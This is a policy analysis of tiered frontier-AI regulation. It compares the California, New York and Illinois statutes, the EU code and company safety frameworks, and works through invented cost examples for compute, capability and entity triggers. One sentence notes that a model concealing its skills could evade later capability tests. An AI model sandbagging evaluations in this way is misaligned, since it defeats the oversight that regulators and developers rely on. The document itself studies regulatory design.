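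A large developer must comply with its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. This makes the thresholds legally important, but it gives developers a reason to write vague ones, because a clear threshold makes a violation easier to prove. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The duties in California's statute depend on compute and revenue, much as the FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on company size. Capability matters only through the developer's own framework. A company that earns $400 million a year does not have to set capability thresholds, however dangerous its model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

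New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized". According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), SB 315 goes significantly further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit.

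An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's clause on thresholds almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers in Illinois will not need a framework or an audit until January 2028. More models will probably be above the threshold by then, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection of more than 200 by 2030.

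### What companies have written

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, compared the code with the safety frameworks of several leading companies. The frameworks resemble the code's tiers in that a company tests a model for dangerous skills and adds safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. But the thresholds vary considerably. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares what three companies have written about cyberattacks.

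| Company | Threshold, in summary | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Capability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Capability |
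| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Expected harm |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | None | |

A model could reach OpenAI's "High" threshold before it reaches Google's. For example, a model that can attack well-defended networks unaided has the capability OpenAI describes, but if only a few vetted security firms can use it, the added harm to society may still be small.

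Anthropic's previous policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Its February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues report that the company still tests for cyberattack skills, but its policy no longer commits it to safeguards based on the results. Semafor reported that the rewrite also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has signed the EU code, which requires tiers for cyberattacks, so it must still define them for the AI Office.

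*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its framework, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure.

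These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues also graded written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve by adopting methods already in use. The vague thresholds are the most serious problem for a tiered scheme, because if two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, there is no reliable way to determine which safeguards the law requires for it.

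### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share, along with a common way to measure them. Companies could still set stricter ones. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the common measure would be the yearly harm that a model adds. For each type of attack, they estimate:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

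Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. With the help of a new model, they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, so the harm rises to $450 million. The model adds $250 million. (These figures are invented.)

The result then depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by 1 if the public can use the model through an online service, by less if access is restricted, and possibly by more if anyone can download it. If the multiplier is 0.2 for vetted users and 2 for a download, a model with $250 million in added harm counts as $50 million or $500 million. If the threshold is $200 million in both cases, the model would need extra safeguards for public release but not for release to vetted users.

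This would let a regulator compare OpenAI's capability thresholds with Google's harm threshold. But small errors in the estimates can change the result a lot. If 4% of attacks succeeded with the model's help instead of 3%, the model would add $400 million in harm instead of $250 million. Anterola and colleagues describe their own figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they would measure whether a new model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress. That measure could cover the language all three companies already use.

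The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reached a similar view after convening experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends estimating risk numerically where that works and using systematic qualitative methods otherwise. The code already allows both, so the AI Office could move towards common tiers for cyberattacks first and wait for better evidence before doing the same for biology.

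### Which models need the expensive tests

A tiered scheme can also determine how thoroughly a model is tested. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends costly safety evaluations only for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. It proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which test for particular kinds of harm, but acknowledges that these benchmarks are still in development.

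If a full evaluation costs $1 million and a quick screening test costs $10,000, fully evaluating the 34 models above the compute threshold in the earlier 200-model example would cost $34 million. Screening all 34 and fully evaluating the 15 with the highest scores would cost about $15.3 million. Screening has the same weakness as the early exit that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, because one misleadingly low score ends the testing. The exception for high-risk uses would catch some dangerous models with low scores, but not a model that its developer intends for ordinary use and its users misuse.

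The EU code is more cautious. It requires the full assessment process for every model in the systemic-risk class, and the main exemption for a similarly safe model is from the outside evaluation. This costs more than the screening that Fernandez Llorca and colleagues recommend, but it relies less on one cheap test.

### A three-tier example

Suppose a law divides the 34 models into three tiers, with these invented duties and costs.

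| Tier | Duties | Yearly cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notify the authority, run light tests, report incidents | $0.2 million |
| 2 | Tier 1 duties, plus outside evaluation and safeguards against misuse | $3 million |
| 3 | Tier 2 duties, plus strong protection against theft and release only to vetted users | $20 million |

Of the 34 models, 18 are harmless and belong in tier 1, 10 are moderately dangerous and belong in tier 2, and 6 are severely dangerous and belong in tier 3. The tests place them as follows.

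| Where the models belong | Placed in tier 1 | Placed in tier 2 | Placed in tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (18 models) | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Tier 2 (10 models) | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Tier 3 (6 models) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The tests place 26 of the 34 models in the correct tier, 6 too low and 2 too high. The duties cost $111 million a year in total. Perfect tests would raise this to $154 million, because more models would get the expensive protection they need. Putting all 34 models in tier 3 would cost $680 million.

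Placing the two models in too high a tier costs their developers about $20 million a year in unnecessary duties. The six models placed too low are more worrying, though the risk varies among them. Two severely dangerous models in tier 2 still have safeguards against misuse but are easier to steal. The severely dangerous model in tier 1 is subject only to light testing and incident reporting.

Suppose a safety margin corrects four of the six models that were placed too low, but also moves three harmless models into tier 2 and one moderately dangerous model into tier 3. Two models are then too low and six too high, and the total cost rises by $65 million to $176 million. About $40 million of the increase pays for necessary protection and $25 million for unnecessary protection. The severely dangerous model in tier 1 stays there because its test result understated the danger by too much for a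 margin to correct.

Better evaluations and wider margins can't help with the other 4 dangerous models, because those models are below the compute floor. Later tests may correct a wrong tier for models above the floor, although a model that conceals its skills could conceal them in those tests too.

Lowering the floor would bring in the missed models. If a floor ten times lower added the 4 dangerous models and 60 harmless ones, tier 1 duties for the 60 would cost $12 million a year. If the tests wrongly placed 3 of the 60 in tier 2, that would add another $8.4 million. Under a law with only one set of duties, as heavy as those in tier 3, the same 60 models would cost $1.2 billion. A lower compute floor is therefore more affordable under a tiered scheme, provided the duties in the bottom tier really are light.

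### Developers who grade themselves

In the EU and the three states, a developer can write the thresholds, run the tests and decide which safeguards the results require. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a reason to place it in a low tier. It might do so without being dishonest, by setting the threshold slightly above the level it expects the model to reach.

Fixing the tiers in advance helps, but a provider can still set them too high from the start or revise them later. The EU code requires the provider to list its changes with reasons, which the AI Office can examine. SB 53 requires a published justification and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. These rules make it harder to hide a weaker threshold, but neither requires a regulator to approve it.

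Outside evaluators can check the test results. Under the EU code, they must be independent of the provider and have enough access, time and computing resources. A provider that looks for qualified evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. After a model is released, the code protects outside researchers from retaliation if they follow certain rules. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

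Illinois relies on auditors, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor receives unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

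The engrossed bill requires a compliance audit, which mostly checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require. Suppose a framework calls for strong safeguards once a model can complete a ten-step attack, and the model completes nine. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test properly and that the framework didn't require the safeguards. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether nine steps should have been enough to trigger them.

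Experts generally favour outside assessment before release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found that 62% to 87% of surveyed experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed it would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% considered it technically feasible. The survey measured expert opinion rather than results, and it covered safety assessments of models, which go further than the compliance audits in Illinois.

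A regulator could set the thresholds itself, but it would know less than developers about new models and might take years to update a rule. Under the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose, developers could still set stricter thresholds, and auditors would have a standard that the developer did not write. In the nine-step example, a minimum of eight steps would have required the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues note that enforcing the minimum would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

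## Which structure suits which duty?

Tiered schemes use compute and capability for different purposes, and many specialists support some division of this kind. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role of training compute, how to set each type and how many thresholds there should be.

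The published recommendations partly support using an "either" trigger for light duties, since a needless report does little harm, and a "both" trigger for severe powers, since a needless suspension does a lot. The arithmetic of the 200-model example supports this approach less.

### Compute first, capability later

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute as an initial filter to select models for scrutiny, oversight and precautionary measures such as security. They recommend capability as the main trigger for additional safety measures, including urgent ones such as pausing. They think compute should not determine whether a developer may go ahead with something dangerous, because it is less directly tied to risk than capability is.

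Some industries limit risk directly. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this, so Koessler and colleagues would mainly use them to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out how a capability could lead to harm, and set the threshold where the risk would exceed that level without safeguards.

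The Institute for Law & AI also treats compute as a filter. It says a law can require capability evaluations for models above the compute threshold, or use them as another way to bring models under the law. It also discusses laws with several compute thresholds. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models, and a safety plan and a permit for larger ones. Koessler and colleagues would presumably object to the permit, because compute alone would determine who needed one.

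Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary, defends the compute filter because, without it, every new model would need tests for dangerous capabilities that many startups could not afford. The article concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that the filter misses. It would also accept a performance test like the one in early versions of SB 1047, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge".

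### Capability as an alternative to compute

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric. For now, it proposes these evaluations only as an "optional alternative" to compute thresholds, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards. It also asks the EU to raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

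The effect of an optional test depends on who chooses which test applies. If the regulator chooses, the law can cover any model that meets either test. If the provider chooses, the law covers only models that meet both. The submission probably means that the provider chooses, since it compares its proposal to an exemption for models derived from already assessed models. In the 200-model example, the law would miss 1 model of concern if the regulator chose and 8 if the provider did.

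*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the AI company Cohere, is more sceptical of fixed compute thresholds. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere's research lab. The paper points out that Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. It also warns that developers could hold down their training compute and improve a model in other ways.

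Cohere suggests covering models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks, with separate rankings for different kinds of model. Regulators could also consider where companies use a model and how many people it affects. Rankings would keep up with the most capable models without new legislation, but a high rank doesn't mean a model is dangerous. A rule for the top 10% of 200 models always covers 20, whether 2 or 60 of the 200 are dangerous. An unfinished model also has no rank, and nobody knows how many people it will affect. These criteria would therefore suit duties that apply after release, such as incident reporting, better than duties that apply during training.

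### When an extra catch is worth the cost

In the 200-model example, moving from a "both" rule to an "either" rule catches 7 more models of concern and about 25 more harmless ones. Let c be the cost of applying a duty to a harmless model. Let v be the net value of applying it to a dangerous one, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the duty. The move pays if:

7v > 25.2c, or v/c > 3.6

Catching one more dangerous model must therefore be worth more than about 3.6 needless catches.

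A capability trigger alone catches 15 models of concern and 9 harmless ones, so it falls between the other two rules. The table shows which rule does best at each value of v/c, ignoring the cost of testing.

| Value of one catch, in needless catches (v/c) | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 2.7 | "Both" |
| 2.7 to 4.3 | Capability alone |
| Above 4.3 | "Either" |

Compute alone is never the best rule in this table, because its main advantage is that it needs no capability tests.

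A heavier duty costs more when it applies to a harmless model, but it also prevents more harm when it applies to a dangerous one. The rule of thumb is therefore right only if v/c falls as duties get heavier. Suppose each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, so its expected harm is $1 billion. These figures, like the others here, are invented.

| Duty | Cost per model | Expected harm avoided | Net value per dangerous model | v/c |
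|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | $50,000 | $1 million | $950,000 | 19 |
| Commissioning an outside evaluation | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million | 9 |
| Suspending the model | $200 million | $800 million | $600 million | 3 |

(The cost of suspension includes the developer's lost revenue and the losses of its users.)

With these figures, an "either" rule is best for reports and evaluations, as the rule of thumb suggests. For suspension, "either" is too broad, but the best rule is capability alone rather than "both". Adding the compute condition would spare 8 harmless models, saving about $1.6 billion, but would leave 3 dangerous ones available, at a cost of $1.8 billion.

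The result for suspension depends heavily on the assumed chance of a disaster. If that chance were 2% instead of 1%, v/c would rise to 7, and even an "either" rule would do more good than harm. But the rule would suspend 18 harmless models simply because they were large, which would be very hard to defend. The calculation includes these suspensions because it treats suspension as automatic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a finding about each model, and a careful finding could avoid most needless suspensions. For a severe power, the quality of that decision probably matters more than the choice between "either" and "both".

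### Adding the cost of the tests

Tests matter more for light duties, because they can cost more than the duty itself. An "either" rule needs 132 more capability tests than a "both" rule and catches 7 more models of concern, or one for every 19 additional tests. If t is the cost of a test, moving from "both" to "either" pays only if:

v > 3.6c + 18.9t

If the duty is to publish a report, a $10,000 screening test would raise the break-even value from $180,000 to about $369,000, which is still below the $950,000 that a report on a dangerous model is worth in the example. A $1 million test would raise it to about $19 million, far more than the report is worth. For suspension, even the $1 million tests would cost little compared with the $200 million at stake for each model.

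For a light duty, the natural alternative is a compute trigger alone. Adding a capability test to make an "either" rule catches 3 more models of concern and 8 more harmless ones, and requires 166 tests. According to the report, this is worthwhile only if a test costs less than about $15,000.

Even that may be too optimistic. If there were 1,660 models below the threshold instead of 166, and still only 4 were dangerous, the test would wrongly flag about 83 harmless models while finding 3 dangerous ones. The needless reports would then cost more than finding those 3 extra models was worth, even if the tests were free. Using compute as a filter for light duties, as recommended, therefore looks better than an "either" rule, unless a regulator can narrow the search to a few small models that stand out on public benchmarks.

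A law can't use the results of an outside evaluation to decide who must commission one, so developers would first have to run a cheaper screening test. If screening costs $10,000 per model and 166 models fall below the compute threshold, extending the evaluation duty to small models with high scores would cost about $3.3 million for each additional dangerous model covered, well below the $9 million that covering one is worth. With 1,660 models, it would cost about $33 million. An "either" trigger can therefore suit outside evaluations only if the screen is accurate or the law limits how many models developers must screen.

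### Dangers that one test cannot detect

A "both" trigger is a poor choice for severe powers if the worst harm could come from models that need little compute. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its aim and searched for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. (These were predictions, and making and using such a compound would take further skills.)

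A "both" rule would miss any tool like this below the compute threshold. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold for a specialised field, as Biden's executive order did for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But the Institute notes that regulators may find it hard to check how much of a model's data is biological, or to decide how much is enough for the lower threshold to apply to a model trained on mixed data. Cohere adds that developers could keep the biological share low to avoid the lower threshold. The compute needed to train such a tool may also eventually be so small that no practical threshold would cover it.

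For dangers like these, a law could use a field-specific capability trigger with no compute condition. This does not require testing every model for biological skills, because a specialised tool's purpose and training data suggest which tests are relevant.

### Regulators without enough testers

A "both" rule might suit a regulator with few staff, because it covers 13 models in the example instead of 45. Each covered model creates work, especially if officials have to review an evaluation or negotiate safeguards.

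But a "both" rule cannot cover a model until someone has tested it. If the regulator had to do the testing and could test only a random half of the 34 models above the compute threshold, it would find about 6 of the 20 models of concern instead of 12. If it could test none, it would find none, though an "either" rule would still cover the 16 models of concern above the compute threshold. So a shortage of testers favours a compute trigger, while a shortage of people to handle the covered models favours a narrower rule.

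A law can reduce the burden on regulators by making developers pay for the tests and by choosing duties that need little official attention. Publishing reports is one such duty, because researchers and journalists can read them even if the regulator has no time to. The burden of a suspension power is harder to reduce, because the government itself needs enough expertise to justify each decision. Adding a compute condition would reduce the number of cases, but it would not help officials decide the remaining ones.

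### Duties that cannot wait for test results

The rule of thumb works poorly for the duty to protect a model against theft during training. This protection is expensive, so under the rule it would get a "both" trigger, which would impose the duty only after training, when the test results arrive. Koessler and colleagues avoid this problem by including security among the precautionary measures that compute can trigger.

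Suppose protecting a model during training costs $10 million. Applying the duty to all 34 models above the compute threshold protects 16 models of concern and wastes $180 million on 18 harmless ones. The duty is worthwhile if protecting each model of concern is worth at least about $11 million more than it costs. A rebuttable presumption could exempt the harmless models later but would not recover the money already spent.

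A duty that is cheap to comply with can also have a capability trigger. For example, requiring a developer to publish the results of a hacking test makes little sense before the model exists. When choosing a trigger, lawmakers therefore need to consider when a duty must begin as well as how much it costs.

### Regulating developers instead of models

A law can also avoid choosing between compute and capability by regulating large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger based on a property of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. Their sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office.)

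Entity-based regulation avoids several problems with measuring compute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law with a compute threshold has to specify whether the repeated work counts. It may also have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Under an entity-based law, a company could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and report major decisions when it makes them.

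An entity trigger also covers risks that aren't tied to a single model. A company might run dozens of small models together, each trained with little compute, or fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government could steal. A model-based duty may not cover either case. Because the entity trigger counts planned spending, it can also impose security duties before training starts.

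Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that capability triggers discourage developers from looking for dangerous skills. A company already covered because of its spending doesn't have that reason to avoid looking, but it may have another if a bad result would bring heavier duties or delay a release.

A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks, for example by treating banks under common control as one group. They also expect few companies to be at the frontier, which would make evasion easy to spot.

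Setting the spending threshold is a more serious difficulty. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company could complete five runs of 2 × 10^26 in a year for $700 million. If its salaries, experiments and other research cost less than $300 million, it would stay below the sample threshold. A lower threshold would cover this company but also more companies with harmless models.

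Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies. If only a manageable number of smaller firms built models with serious biological risks, a separate entity-based law might cover them. If many people could build such models, governments might consider restricting the models' use and possession, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, but they would support large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

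An entity trigger could still miss a small developer with a capable model. The invented model Kestrel has a high hacking score but cost about $21 million to train, so its developer could easily spend less than $100 million a year. A 10^26 compute threshold would miss Kestrel too.

In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest it might be reasonable to add a trigger for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. They would use it cautiously, because experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and what evidence would prove that a model has them. Combined with the spending threshold, this would be an "either" trigger that uses company size instead of compute.

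A capability trigger for small models would not require every small developer to run expensive tests, but it would again give developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The regulator would need to check public benchmark results and incident reports, and test the few small models that gave cause for concern. If the regulator confirmed that Kestrel was dangerous, it could require the developer to report incidents, protect the model from theft and restrict access to it. These duties would start too late to protect Kestrel from theft during training or to recall copies that people had already downloaded.
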